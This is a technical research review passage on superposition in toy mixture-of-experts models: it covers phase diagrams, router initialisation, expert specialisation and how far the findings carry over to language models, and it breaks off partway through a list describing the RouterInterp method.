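To avoid the shrinking batch problem, these runs should all give each expert the same amount of training data, for example by increasing the batch size in proportion to E/k. Another useful run would train the 20-dimensional dense model with a penalty on its hidden values, adjusted until its loss equals that of the experts. If the experts still had less superposition at equal loss, that would be evidence of an advantage.

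### What is known about each setting

Of the three settings, Chaudhari and colleagues varied only feature sparsity on its own in the main comparison. They found that the dense model holds more features per dimension than four experts with the same total dimensions at every sparsity they tested. Losses can be meaningfully compared only between models at the same sparsity, because sparser data is a different task, as Elhage and colleagues note in a similar experiment.

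The clearest evidence on the number of experts comes from the much smaller phase-diagram models, where m is fixed and k = 1. As Chaudhari and colleagues added experts to these models, the average loss fell and results became more erratic from one setting to the next, especially when there were about as many experts as features. Adding experts of a fixed size therefore improves reconstruction, at least with two or three features. Nobody has shown that it reduces superposition within each expert in models with 100 features.

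The effect of k on superposition is unknown because the main comparison never varies k alone. Evidence from trained language models does not isolate the effect either. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found that single neurons were easier to match to single concepts in models with a lower k/E, but the existing models they compared also differed in the number and size of their experts.

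## Whether the phase changes survive routing

In the dense toy model, a small change in sparsity or importance can abruptly change how the network stores a feature. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that neither variable causes such jumps once the model has experts and a router. They base this on phase diagrams of very small models, which look smoother than the diagrams for dense models. But routing is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

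### How to draw a phase diagram for experts

A dense model has one hidden space, so its phase diagram needs only one panel. A mixture-of-experts model needs a panel for each expert, because a feature can have a dimension to itself in one expert and be absent from another. Chaudhari and colleagues drew theirs in four steps:

1. They fixed the number of features n, the number of dimensions per expert m and the number of experts E, with one expert active at a time (k = 1).
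2. They set up a grid with feature sparsity S from 0.1 to 1 on one axis and the relative importance of the last feature from 0.1 to 3 on the other.
3. They trained ten models for each cell, probably with the balancing term, and kept the one with the lowest loss.
4. For each expert in that model, they measured how strongly it stores the last feature and how much other features overlap with it.

They compared the results with a dense model of m dimensions, which has the same number of active dimensions.

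Elhage and colleagues covered a wider range in 2022, with importance up to 10 and density down to 0.01. Even spacing in S also leaves little room for sparse inputs. Densities below 0.1 take up a ninth of an evenly spaced axis from S = 0.1 to S = 1, but half of a logarithmic density axis from 1 to 0.01. At S = 1, every input is zero, so the model has nothing to learn.

Elhage and colleagues discarded the worst of their ten runs and averaged the other nine, which tends to blur borders because the average is intermediate wherever runs disagree. The mixture-of-experts study kept only the best of its ten runs, which should make borders sharper. The choice of runs therefore can't explain why the expert diagrams look smoother, which is some evidence that the difference is real.

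### The three setups

Chaudhari and colleagues tested two features with one dimension per expert, and three features with one or two dimensions per expert, raising the number of experts from one to the number of features in each setup. The dense models' phase diagrams have sharp borders between regions. With more experts, the regions shade into each other, and one expert tends to favour the most important feature. At sparsities between about 0.48 and 0.7, Chaudhari and colleagues describe a mixed band instead of a clean border.

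The difference appears with only two experts, even when the hidden space could hold every feature by using superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore think treating a mixture-of-experts model as a collection of dense models is misleading. Results also vary more between nearby cells as the number of experts rises, which they attribute to less stable training.

The sharp borders in the third setup follow from a slightly longer version of the two-feature calculation. For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compare four arrangements. The model can drop the last feature, drop one of the other two, pair the last feature with another in opposite directions, or pair the other two and give the last feature its own dimension. If importance multiplies the error, the results (worked out here) are:

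- When the last feature is less important than the others, it shares a dimension below the same density as in the two-feature model, and the model drops it above that density.
- When it is more important, it has its own dimension at every density. The other two share a dimension below a density of 4/7, and the model drops one of them above it.

With sparse inputs, the last feature therefore jumps from half a dimension to a whole one as its importance passes that of the others.

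### Why routing could remove a jump

In the dense two-feature model, sharing the dimension and giving it to one feature are separate solutions. But when the router sends each input to the expert for its larger feature, each expert stores its own feature with a slight tilt towards the other, and this tilt grows smoothly with density.

The same is true when importance multiplies the feature's value, as Chaudhari and colleagues describe. At a density of 0.5, with zero biases, the tilts (worked out here) are:

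| Strength of feature 2 relative to feature 1 | Tilt of feature 1's expert | Tilt of feature 2's expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2° | 2° |
| 0.5 | 10° | 8° |
| 1 | 13° | 13° |
| 3 | 6° | 7° |

There is no jump because neither expert receives the other expert's feature alone, so opposite directions have no benefit. Both weights in an expert are therefore positive, and the best direction is the leading eigenvector of a matrix whose entries are all positive. Such a matrix has only one leading direction, which changes smoothly with the entries.

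But an expert can still jump between solutions if importance multiplies the error instead, as in the 2022 model. If feature 2 is unimportant enough, even the expert that receives the inputs in which feature 2 is larger does better by storing feature 1. At a density of 0.5 with zero biases and no tilt, storing either feature gives the same loss when feature 2's importance is 0.14. With the tilt, this happens at about 0.09. Both options then have a loss of about 0.013, while the loss for directions between them rises to about 0.015 (also worked out here). The best direction therefore jumps as importance crosses this value, even though the router stays the same. An importance of 0.09 is just outside the range of the published diagrams.

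### Other explanations for the smoother panels

#### Extra dimensions

Matching the number of active dimensions gives the mixture-of-experts models more dimensions in total:

| Features | Dimensions per expert | Total with one expert (dense) | Total with two experts | Total with three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A dense model with at least as many dimensions as features can store all the features at right angles to each other at any sparsity, so it has no phase change. All but one of the mixture-of-experts models in the table have that many dimensions in total. The exception has three features and two experts with one dimension each. It is the most useful case for testing whether phase changes survive routing, because its two dimensions are too few to store all three features at right angles.

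#### Expert numbers

The numbering of experts is arbitrary, because swapping two experts along with their rows in the router leaves the model's output unchanged. The expert that stores the last feature might therefore be expert 1 in one cell and expert 2 in the next. If every cell had one expert for each feature, but in random order, the panel for expert 1 would be a speckled mix of cells where the last feature is stored and cells where it is absent. At low resolution or after smoothing, this could look like a gradual change.

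The solution is to renumber the experts in each cell to match those in neighbouring cells as closely as possible. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) develops an algorithm that aligns independently trained mixture-of-experts models by their weights. Two or three experts have only two or six possible orders, so trying them all is enough. An expert's weights can also change sign without affecting its output, so comparing interference matrices is safer than comparing weights.

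If the experts were numbered completely at random, their panels would look alike on average. But one expert is more strongly associated with the most important feature, which suggests that something distinguishes the experts. Chaudhari and colleagues may have sorted them or started every cell from the same random weights. The handling of empty inputs could also distinguish them.

If the code sends every empty input to expert 1, the balancing term pushes the other inputs towards expert 2. With two features, more than half of the inputs are empty when S is above 0.71, and expert 2 then receives all the other inputs and behaves like a dense model. With three features, this happens above S = 0.79. The two-feature value is close to the upper end of the mixed band, which may be a coincidence. Checking how the code breaks ties would settle the question.

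#### Training noise

Even the best of ten runs may miss the best solution. If each run has a 10% chance of finding it, all ten miss it in 35% of cells, compared with 11% of cells at a 20% chance and 3% at a 30% chance. Near a border, cells where every run missed the best solution would be scattered among cells where at least one run found it, so a sharp border would look like a mixed region. Nearby cells vary more as the number of experts rises, which suggests that this problem gets worse with more experts.

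The location of the mixed band also fits this explanation. The dense two-feature border depends on how importance enters the model (calculated for this report):

| Relative importance of the last feature | Border if importance multiplies the error | Border if importance multiplies the feature's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | S = 0.84 | S = 0.62 |
| 1 | S = 0.43 | S = 0.43 |
| 3 | S = 0.64 | S = 0.59 |

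With the method Chaudhari and colleagues describe, the whole border lies between S = 0.43 and about S = 0.63. The mixed band covers much of the same range. If the router sends nearly all inputs to one expert in some runs, that expert should have the same border as a dense model. A diagram that combines those runs with runs that divide the inputs more evenly would look mixed in about the same range as the band.

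### Smooth changes in models without experts

Even the dense two-feature model may change gradually when the features are equally important. The usual calculation compares an antipodal pair, W = [1, −1], with dropping one feature. But the model can also use W = [0.71, −0.71] with a bias of p/2 on both outputs. Before the ReLU, this solution's squared error is p/3 − p²/4, the same as the error from dropping a feature (worked out here). The ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, which can only reduce the error, so this solution is at least as good as dropping a feature at every density p. As inputs become denser, the network could gradually shrink its weights without ever dropping a feature.

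#### The capacity-allocation rule

Scherlis and colleagues explain more generally when to expect a jump. They treat capacity, their name for feature dimensionality, as a limited resource. A feature's marginal benefit is how much the loss falls when the feature gets slightly more capacity. At the best allocation, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit. A feature whose benefit stays above that level gets a full dimension, and one whose benefit stays below it gets no capacity.

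The result depends on how the marginal benefit changes as a feature gains capacity. Diminishing returns favor spreading capacity over several features, and each feature's share can change smoothly. Increasing returns favor concentrating it, so each feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a model that estimates a weighted sum of squared features. Its weights vᵢ serve as the importances. If every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

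(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature. It is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. High kurtosis makes interference matter less relative to storing each feature at the right strength. The best capacity for feature i is

Cᵢ = ((κ − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (κ − 3)

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The number λ is the same for all features and makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. This formula applies when κ is above 3. At lower values, features get all or nothing.

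A feature that is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise spread evenly around zero, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p). Sharing therefore becomes possible at densities below 0.6, close to the 4/7 of the dense toy model. Scherlis and colleagues give formulas for the borders when one feature differs in importance from the rest. For six features in three dimensions, these formulas give the following values (worked out here):

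| Density p | Kurtosis | Feature ignored below an importance of | Feature has its own dimension above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.5 |

Without a router, the feature jumps from no capacity to a full dimension when its importance passes 1, provided the density is 0.6 or more. At a density of 0.1, its capacity rises steadily with importance, from 0 at an importance of 0.18 to a full dimension at 2.1. Its capacity is 0.21 when its importance is 0.5, and 0.5 when its importance is 1. The sharp border therefore ends at a critical point, and the change is continuous at lower densities.

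The dense toy model doesn't completely follow this pattern. When Scherlis and colleagues trained it on six features in three dimensions, they found a large region where the feature's capacity stays close to 1/2, presumably because features form antipodal pairs. Their theoretical model puts all partly represented features into one large group, where capacity can divide in any ratio, whereas the dense toy model forms many small groups, and the capacities in each must add up to a whole number.

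An expert with one dimension can also split it between features in any ratio. In the earlier example of two equal features at a density of 0.5, each tilted expert uses about 95% of its dimension for its own feature and 5% for the other. The smoother panels could therefore result from each expert having only one dimension and receiving inputs that no longer favour an even antipodal pair.

#### Smooth changes in larger models

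Jermyn and colleagues found another gradual change in a dense network. They varied how often features appeared in a task of recovering 512 features from 64 dimensions. The share of neurons that respond to only one feature peaked at a frequency of about 0.03, when 16 features were active on average. It fell almost to zero when about 128 were active, twice the number of dimensions. Between these two points, single-feature neurons became steadily fewer and weaker as neurons that respond to many features replaced them, with no sign of a sharp transition.

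Jermyn and colleagues studied a slightly different question from the one in the toy model. They fixed the projection in advance, so their network only had to learn how to decode it. They explain the phase change using compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements. When few features are active, the network can recover them almost exactly, but when too many are active, it can only approximate them, which requires a different method.

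In a model with thousands of features, a smooth average can also hide many individual jumps. Guo and colleagues measured the effective number of stored features as

r = (Σᵢ sᵢ²)² / Σᵢ sᵢ⁴

where sᵢ is the length of feature i's direction. If K features have the same length and the rest have length 0, r equals K. This number rises smoothly with width, although each feature is mostly either stored or absent. The result is similar when some features are moderately more common than others. The most frequent features then tend to enter first, and the model needs more dimensions before it stores every feature.

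A panel for a single feature could show a jump that this average hides. The phase diagrams of Chaudhari and colleagues follow only one feature, so such averaging cannot explain why their panels look smooth. But the results of Guo and colleagues show that a toy model can have a continuous transition without experts.

### The transition to specialised experts

Mixture-of-experts models also have their own phase transition, which physicists derived long before toy models of superposition. In *Statistical Mechanics of the Mixture of Experts* (1996), Kang and Oh studied a model with two experts. A gate divides the input space in two with a flat boundary, and each expert gives a yes-or-no answer using a linear rule. A "teacher" network of the same design, with fixed weights, supplies the correct answers. Kang and Oh asked how many training examples a "student" network needs before it learns to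 divide inputs between its experts as the teacher does.

Kang and Oh considered the limit in which the number of input dimensions and the number of examples both go to infinity at a fixed ratio. At a noise level of 5 in their units, the transition occurs at 51.5 examples per input dimension. Below this point, the student's gate has no overlap with the teacher's. The gate divides the inputs little better than at random, and each student expert resembles both teacher experts equally. Above it, the overlap rises continuously from zero, and each student expert increasingly matches one teacher expert. The error on new examples is also continuous, but its slope changes abruptly at the transition. A version with four experts and two levels of gates has two such transitions, and the top gate learns its division first.

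The derivation uses an approximation that is exact only at high noise, but its results are usually qualitatively correct for problems of this kind. Kang and Oh thought the continuous transition was an advantage, because similar networks without a gate specialise through a discontinuous transition.

In this transition, the amount of training data affects whether the experts have different roles. The toy model's phase diagrams instead show how sparsity and importance affect whether a feature shares a dimension. Experts can specialise in different features whether or not there is a sharp border between dropping a feature and having it share a dimension, so a continuous transition to specialised experts is not evidence that the dense model's phase changes disappear.

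Even so, both could appear in the same diagram, because sparse inputs provide fewer useful examples. With two features at S = 0.95, only 9.75% of inputs contain any feature, and 0.25% contain both. If every cell is trained for the same number of steps, the experts may have enough data to specialise at moderate sparsity but not at high sparsity. Training the sparse cells for longer would move this transition but not a border in the best solution.

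### A test for a sharp change

The clearest test is to track the losses of the competing solutions and check whether they cross, as Elhage and colleagues did for the pentagon and the two antipodal pairs. Their model was hard to train, so they fitted it several times at each setting and took the solution with the lowest loss. They also plotted the worse solutions, which showed the loss curve for each arrangement.

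During training, a network can keep its old arrangement of features after a different one becomes favoured. Chen and colleagues calculated which arrangement of six features in two dimensions Bayesian inference would favour as the amount of data grows. The calculation accounts for both loss and complexity, so a simpler arrangement can be favoured when data are scarce. They predicted a switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and sampling showed it between 600 and 700. But they never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon during ordinary training.

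For the mixture-of-experts model, a test could therefore work as follows:

1. Choose a line across the phase diagram, for example by fixing the importance and varying the density in small logarithmic steps.
2. Start training separately from each plausible arrangement of experts and router weights.
3. After each small change in density, continue from the weights of the previous step. Go along the line in both directions.
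4. Match the experts between steps, and plot the loss of every arrangement, including the worse ones.

The change is sharp if two curves cross and training in between doesn't turn one arrangement into the other. There is no jump if the arrangements merge, or if a single arrangement stays best and changes gradually. The results may also depend on whether the network switches at different densities in the two directions, which would show that both solutions remain stable near the border.

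The two-feature calculation gives a prediction for this test. Suppose that feature 2 has half the strength of feature 1, and that two experts each have one dimension. The losses of three arrangements, worked out here, are:

| Density p | Inputs divided by their larger feature | All inputs to one expert, antipodal pair | All inputs to one expert, feature 2 dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.0077 |
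| 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| 0.8 | 0.017 | 0.080 | 0.027 |

The losses of the two single-expert arrangements cross at a density of 0.44 (S = 0.56), as in the dense model. The divided arrangement has a lower loss than either at every density shown, and its directions change smoothly. A model should therefore have no sharp border here if it divides its inputs well, but it should keep the dense model's border if it sends everything to a single expert. A crossing is more likely with three features and two one-dimensional experts, because at least one feature must still share a dimension or be left out.

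Chaudhari and colleagues trained ten models for each cell. If they saved the results, they could run a first version of this test without training new models, by plotting all ten losses instead of only the lowest. Separate bands of loss that cross would be evidence of a hidden sharp border. A single band along which the experts' directions change steadily would support the researchers' conclusion that the jump has disappeared.

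## Which features each expert comes to represent

The phase diagrams follow a single feature across every expert. Another question is which features a given expert ends up storing, and whether training or the starting weights decide this. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that experts "naturally organize around coherent feature combinations when initialized appropriately". Their experiments give better evidence that this organization depends on initialization than that it arises naturally.

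### A definition based on features

Chaudhari and colleagues call an expert specialised in a feature if it meets two conditions:

- The router sends it every input in which only that feature is active. They then say that the expert "occupies" the feature.
- The expert stores the feature with relatively little interference.

"Toy Models of Superposition with Mixture-of-Experts Layers" uses this definition with k = 1, where each expert's region is a convex cone. Each feature then has exactly one occupier, the expert with the largest router weight for it, unless experts tie for the largest weight.

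An expert can meet one condition without the other. In the earlier example with two experts and one unimportant feature, expert 2 occupied feature 2 but had a lower loss if it stored feature 1.

Chaudhari and colleagues propose this definition as an alternative to judging specialisation by how evenly the router spreads inputs. An even load is a poor guide to what the experts learn. Assigning inputs at random, for example, gives every expert the same load but does nothing to make them learn different things. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that very different experts can also have equal loads.

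*Demons in the Detail* (2025) describes how balancing can work against specialisation when the balancing loss applies within each small batch. If most of the text in a batch comes from one domain, the router has to spread that domain over all the experts. In research on language models, specialisation usually means that experts handle different kinds of input, although *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) finds that each expert serves many unrelated features.

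### Three ways to start the router

To test how the router's starting weights affect storage, Chaudhari and colleagues used 20 features and four experts with five dimensions each, with k = 1. Importance fell exponentially from one feature to the next. They set the starting router weights by hand in three ways. In the two "k-hot" versions, each expert's row has a 1 for five features and a 0 for the rest. (This k has nothing to do with the number of active experts.)

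| Router at the start | Features each expert starts with | Features stored with little interference |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | One each | That feature and no other |
| Ordered k-hot | The five most important for expert 1, the next five for expert 2, and so on | Four of expert 1's five; the other experts stored neither their own features nor expert 1's this way |
| Random k-hot | Five each, with the important features scattered at random | Only the most important feature or features of each expert's five |

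The ordered version divides importance very unevenly among the experts. If each feature is 30% less important than the one before, as in the other models with 20 features, expert 1's group has 83% of the total importance, and the other three groups have 14%, 2.4% and 0.4% (calculated for this report). Experts 3 and 4 therefore start with almost nothing worth storing.

In the random version, each expert kept important features from its own group. This is the best evidence that the router's starting weights matter, because all four experts train on the same loss and should all store the same few important features if they also received the same inputs.

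When all features were equally important, they all ended up in superposition. Even so, the features an expert started with had lower superposition scores, averaging 1.03 standard deviations below that expert's mean. If each expert started with five of the 20 features, the gap could be at most 1.73 standard deviations, and only if the starting group accounted for all the variation in scores. A gap of 1.03 means that it accounted for roughly a third of the variation (this report's calculation). This is a noticeable effect, but the gap could still be tiny in absolute terms if an expert's scores were all close together.

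### How sparse the data were

The results for the three routers are labeled S = 0.1. Taken literally, this means each feature is active in 90% of inputs, so a typical input contains 18 of the 20 features.

A dense model would hardly use superposition on such data either. Elhage and colleagues trained one with 20 features and five dimensions, the same size as one of these experts, and when every feature was always active, it stored only the five most important features, without overlap. So if the label is right, expert 1's four cleanly stored features are not evidence that routing reduces superposition. Occupying a feature would also mean little in practice, because inputs with only one active feature would almost never occur.

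There are reasons to think that the label is a mistake and that the density, not the sparsity, was 0.1. Chaudhari and colleagues used that density in their other experiment with 20 features, and it fits the results better. With a k-hot router, the two readings give each expert very different data (worked out here, with empty inputs shared evenly):

| Feature density | Density of an expert's own features in its inputs | Density of other features in its inputs |
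|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

At a density of 0.9, all four experts would receive nearly the same data, so each should behave like the dense model and store the five most important features at right angles. In the ordered version, experts 2 to 4 did not do this.

The diagonal router gives a clearer test. Expert 4 starts with feature 4, so it receives the inputs in which feature 4 is the largest of the first four features. (When none of those four is active, all the experts tie.) A bias can supply a feature's average value, so the benefit of storing the feature is roughly its importance times its variance in the expert's inputs. If importance falls by 30% per feature, starting from 0.7, the benefits for expert 4 (worked out here, leaving out the ties) are:

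| Feature | Benefit at a density of 0.9 | Benefit at a density of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| 4 (its own) | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

At a density of 0.9, feature 4 is nearly always high in these inputs, so the bias can supply most of its value. Five other features would be more useful to store, so an expert with five dimensions should drop feature 4. At a density of 0.1, feature 4 is about three times as useful to store as any other feature. The trained expert stored its own feature cleanly, which matches the prediction for the lower density.

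If the density was 0.1, sharing dimensions would have been worthwhile, so clean storage is stronger evidence that routing has an effect. But as data become sparser, dense models also keep their most important features out of superposition at first. An expert that stores only its most important features cleanly may be doing what any small dense network would do with the same inputs. Training a dense model with five dimensions at the same density would show whether routing makes a difference.

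### A thousand experts from each kind of start

The larger experiment has 100 features and ten experts with ten dimensions each. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models whose routers started with k-hot rows and another 100 with Xavier initialisation, a standard method that draws random starting weights with a spread based on the layer's size. Each method therefore produced 1,000 experts.

The table groups the experts by how many monosemantic features they store. The percentages are the average share of inputs that reach an expert when its monosemantic features are active, either along with other features or alone. An even split would give each expert 10% of all inputs.

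| Monosemantic features | Experts (Xavier) | Active with others | Alone | Experts (k-hot) | Active with others | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | – | – | 335 | – | – |
| 1 | 387 | 17.9% | 67.2% | 382 | 23.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 138 | 30.3% | 95.7% | 227 | 46.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 13 | 40.2% | 100% | 47 | 62.0% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 14.7% | 100% | 8 | 70.3% | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | – | – | 1 | 74.8% | 100% |

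#### How many features the experts store cleanly

The rows add up to 706 monosemantic features with Xavier initialisation and 1,014 with k-hot (totals calculated for this report). Each expert has ten dimensions but averages only about 0.7 monosemantic features with Xavier and 1.0 with k-hot. Nearly half of the Xavier experts and a third of the k-hot experts have none.

These numbers are low, given that each model has 100 dimensions in total, enough for a dense model to give every feature its own. On average, each expert stored only one of its features cleanly, although it had exactly enough dimensions to store its whole group at right angles if the k-hot routers assigned ten features to each expert.

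Chaudhari and colleagues do not give the feature sparsity, the importances or the cut-off for calling a feature monosemantic in this experiment, so it is hard to judge how low the numbers really are. Importance was probably unequal, since every feature was in superposition in the smaller model when importance was equal. If each feature was 30% less important than the one before, the top seven would have 92% of the total importance, and few others would be worth storing. If importance fell more gradually, the experts would be storing many useful features in superposition or not at all.

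#### Whether the router sends those features to the right expert

Since every feature has exactly one occupier, the 67.2% in the table means that 260 of the 387 Xavier experts with one monosemantic feature occupy it. Only about 39 would do so if routing and storage were unrelated, so the link between them is strong. About 400 of the 1,000 Xavier experts meet both conditions of the definition for the features they store cleanly, compared with 665 of the k-hot experts.

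The link is much weaker when other features are active. A k-hot expert with one monosemantic feature receives 24% of the inputs that contain that feature along with others. The rest go to experts that may not store the feature. At a density of 0.1, only about one in 34,000 of the inputs containing a particular feature contains nothing else, so the 100% in the table applies to very few inputs.

The k-hot percentages also help estimate the missing sparsity. If the router kept its starting weights, an expert would receive about 24% of the inputs containing one of its features at a density of 0.1, but only about 11% at a density of 0.9 (calculated for this report). The measured value is 23.9%. For inputs with two of its features active, the calculation at a density of 0.1 gives 46%, which is also close to the value in the table. For three, it is less accurate, giving 68% when the measured value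 is 62%. The density was therefore probably about 0.1, and the router probably changed little during training.

#### Load balance

The usage figures do not support Chaudhari and colleagues' suggestion that meeting the two conditions encourages a balanced load. Xavier experts with one or two monosemantic features received 9.6% of all inputs on average. Because the average over all experts must be 10%, those with none received about 10.5%. In the k-hot models, experts with and without monosemantic features both received about 10% (the figures for experts with none were calculated for this report). An expert can evidently receive a full share of the inputs without having any monosemantic features.

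Experts with more monosemantic features reportedly receive fewer inputs overall. In the Xavier models, this trend is based on only 14 experts. Thirteen had three monosemantic features and received an average of 8.4% of inputs, while one had four and received 1.4%. The k-hot models show no clear trend.

### What training adds to the starting weights

If the code rescales the gate weights and has no balancing term, the router keeps its starting weights, and these alone determine which expert takes each feature. In the k-hot models, Chaudhari and colleagues chose each expert's group of features, and training determined only which features each expert stored and how cleanly. Every feature that an expert stored cleanly came from its own group, so experts do adapt to the inputs they receive.

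The Xavier models are the better test of what happens when nobody arranges the features into separate groups. Random weights still determine which features go with which expert. Routing and storage remain linked, but fewer features are monosemantic and more experts have no monosemantic features.

Theoretical work on other tasks shows that a router can learn to divide inputs among experts. In *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied a classification problem whose inputs fall into several clusters. They proved that a single expert of the type they studied cannot exceed 87.5% accuracy, while a mixture of such experts can reach nearly 100%. The router's weights all start at zero, so it initially scores all experts equally. Each expert comes to specialise in at least one cluster, determined by its own random starting weights.

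Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, proved a similar result for predicting continuous values and described how the division develops:

1. By chance, each expert's starting weights match one cluster's task slightly better than the others.
2. Training amplifies these small differences until each expert is noticeably better at one task.
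3. The router learns from the differences and sends each cluster to a suitable expert.

In these models the router adapts to existing differences between the experts, whereas in the toy model the experts adapt to the router's starting weights. To let the router learn, both groups of researchers multiply the chosen expert's output by its original softmax probability, as in *Switch Transformers*.

The toy model's features are independent, so its data contain no clusters in which experts could specialize. If the features are equally important, any division into groups of the same size is as good as any other. The toy experiments therefore cannot test whether experts come to represent meaningful groups of features, only whether they represent the groups that the router assigns to them.

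Such a test would be possible if the gate weight were the original softmax share, as in these two studies, and the data contained groups of features that tend to appear together. Researchers could then train several models with the same starting router but different starting experts, and several more with the same starting experts but different starting routers. If the same expert ends up with the same features whenever the router's starting weights are the same, those weights decide the division. If experts instead divide the features according to the groups in the data from many different starting points, training has found those groups.

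## How far the toy results carry over to language models

In the toy model, the router receives every feature separately, the features are independent, the experts only copy their input, and no direction in the hidden layer is special. Language models differ on all four points. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge several of these simplifications and are unsure whether their results transfer. Some of the simplifications probably make routing look more effective than it is, while others hide benefits it could have.

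### A router that receives compressed features

The router in a language model receives the token's vector, in which features may already overlap. If feature i has direction dᵢ in that vector and vₑ is expert e's row of router weights, the expert's score is

sₑ = Σᵢ (vₑ·dᵢ) xᵢ

Training can adjust only vₑ, so features with similar directions get similar weights. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove a bound of this kind and test it on five trained models. In those models, tokens with similar vectors always had similar router scores. Tokens with very different vectors sometimes did as well, so unrelated inputs can be sent to the same expert.

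Opposite feature directions restrict the router even more (derived in this report). Suppose features 1 and 2 have directions d and −d, and expert e has the highest score when feature 1 appears alone. Then vₑ·d is larger than vⱼ·d for every other expert j. For feature 2 all the signs flip, so expert e has the lowest score. A linear router without biases therefore can't send both features to the same expert when each appears alone, whereas the toy model allows any grouping. Real routers are less constrained than this example, because few pairs of features in a large vector are exactly opposite and other active features also affect the scores.

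In a language model, the experts receive the same compressed vector, so any interference already in it reaches whichever expert runs. The toy model's measures count only the overlap between features within each expert. The toy model therefore probably overstates how well routing keeps features apart in language models.

### Features that occur together and features that never do

In photographs, fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together, as do windows and doors. Elhage and colleagues imitated this in the dense model with bundles of features that are always active together. They also tried sets in which only one feature can be active at a time.

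The network stored features from the same bundle at right angles when there was enough room, and tended to put features that never occurred together in opposite directions. With less room, it placed features from the same bundle close together, so that they interfered positively. With even less, it merged them into one direction that represented their combined strength.

In a mixture-of-experts model, these preferences push the router in opposite directions. The table shows the average squared error for two equally important features when both are active and only one expert runs (k = 1). The figures were calculated for this report and assume zero biases and feature values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the features are in different experts, the router chooses the expert for the feature with the larger value.

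| Where the two features are | Dimensions used | Error when both are active |
|---|---|---|
| Same expert, at right angles | 2 | 0 |
| Same expert, same direction | 1 | 0.083 |
| Different experts | 2 | 0.167 |
| Same expert, opposite directions | 1 | 0.333 |

Features that often occur together should share an expert if it has room to store them at right angles. If it doesn't, putting them in separate experts is better than storing them in opposite directions in the same one. Giving both features the same direction works only if they nearly always appear together, because they can't then be told apart.

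For features that never occur together, opposite directions (the bottom row of the table) are the best choice, because they cause no error and use only one dimension. It can therefore be useful for the router to group features that occur together, so that none are lost, and also features that never occur together, because they can share a dimension.

A model can sometimes satisfy both pressures. Suppose there are four bundles of two features, only one bundle is active at a time, and two experts have two dimensions each. Expert 1 can store bundle A's features at right angles to each other and bundle B's in the opposite directions, while expert 2 does the same for bundles C and D. If the router sends each bundle to its own expert, the model reconstructs every input perfectly. Routing halves the number of active dimensions relative to a dense model with four dimensions, but superposition stays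 the same, at two features per dimension.

Running more experts per token weakens the pressure to put features that occur together in the same expert, because two features in different experts can both be represented if both experts run. The router selects four of 32 experts per token in gpt-oss-20b and eight of 64 in OLMoE-1B-7B, so these models can spread a group of co-occurring features over several experts.

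The toy model assumes that features occur independently, which could bias its results. Independent features give the router no clean way to divide the inputs, so the toy model may understate how much routing can improve reconstruction. It may also understate how much superposition remains, because features that never occur together can share a dimension without causing errors, however common they are.

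#### Correlations in real text

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the artificial features with 10,000 common words. Each input records which of these words appear in a passage of text. They found that interference can help when features are correlated. For example, "December" contributes to the output for "Christmas", which is often correct because the two words tend to appear together. This happened mostly in networks with narrow hidden layers or with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. In these networks, words with related meanings formed clusters.

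The count of features per dimension can be misleading when interference is helpful. Prieto and colleagues show that when a network relies fully on correlations, its squared weights add up to the number of hidden dimensions, however many features it covers. The count is then exactly 1, the value Chaudhari and colleagues use to mark monosemantic storage. For instance, twelve features spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions would each have a squared norm of 1/6, giving a count of 1 (this report's calculation), even though all twelve share the same two dimensions.

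Clusters of this kind also affect routing, because a linear router tends to send related features with similar directions to the same experts. Load balancing can counteract this. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a balancing loss makes the router ignore any direction that all the tokens share. They saw signs of this effect in gpt-oss-20b, which has such a loss, but not in Trinity-Mini-Base, which balances its experts without one. The two models also differ in other ways, including the training algorithm.

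### Unrelated features in the same expert

*RouterInterp* provides evidence on how trained routers group features by comparing two hypotheses. In one, each expert handles a coherent domain, such as medical text. In the other, which Lasy and colleagues call superposed specialisation, each expert handles a collection of narrow, largely unrelated topics.

They tested these in four steps:

1. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model's activity.
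2. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predict when the router selects it.
3. A language model described each feature in words, and they sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.
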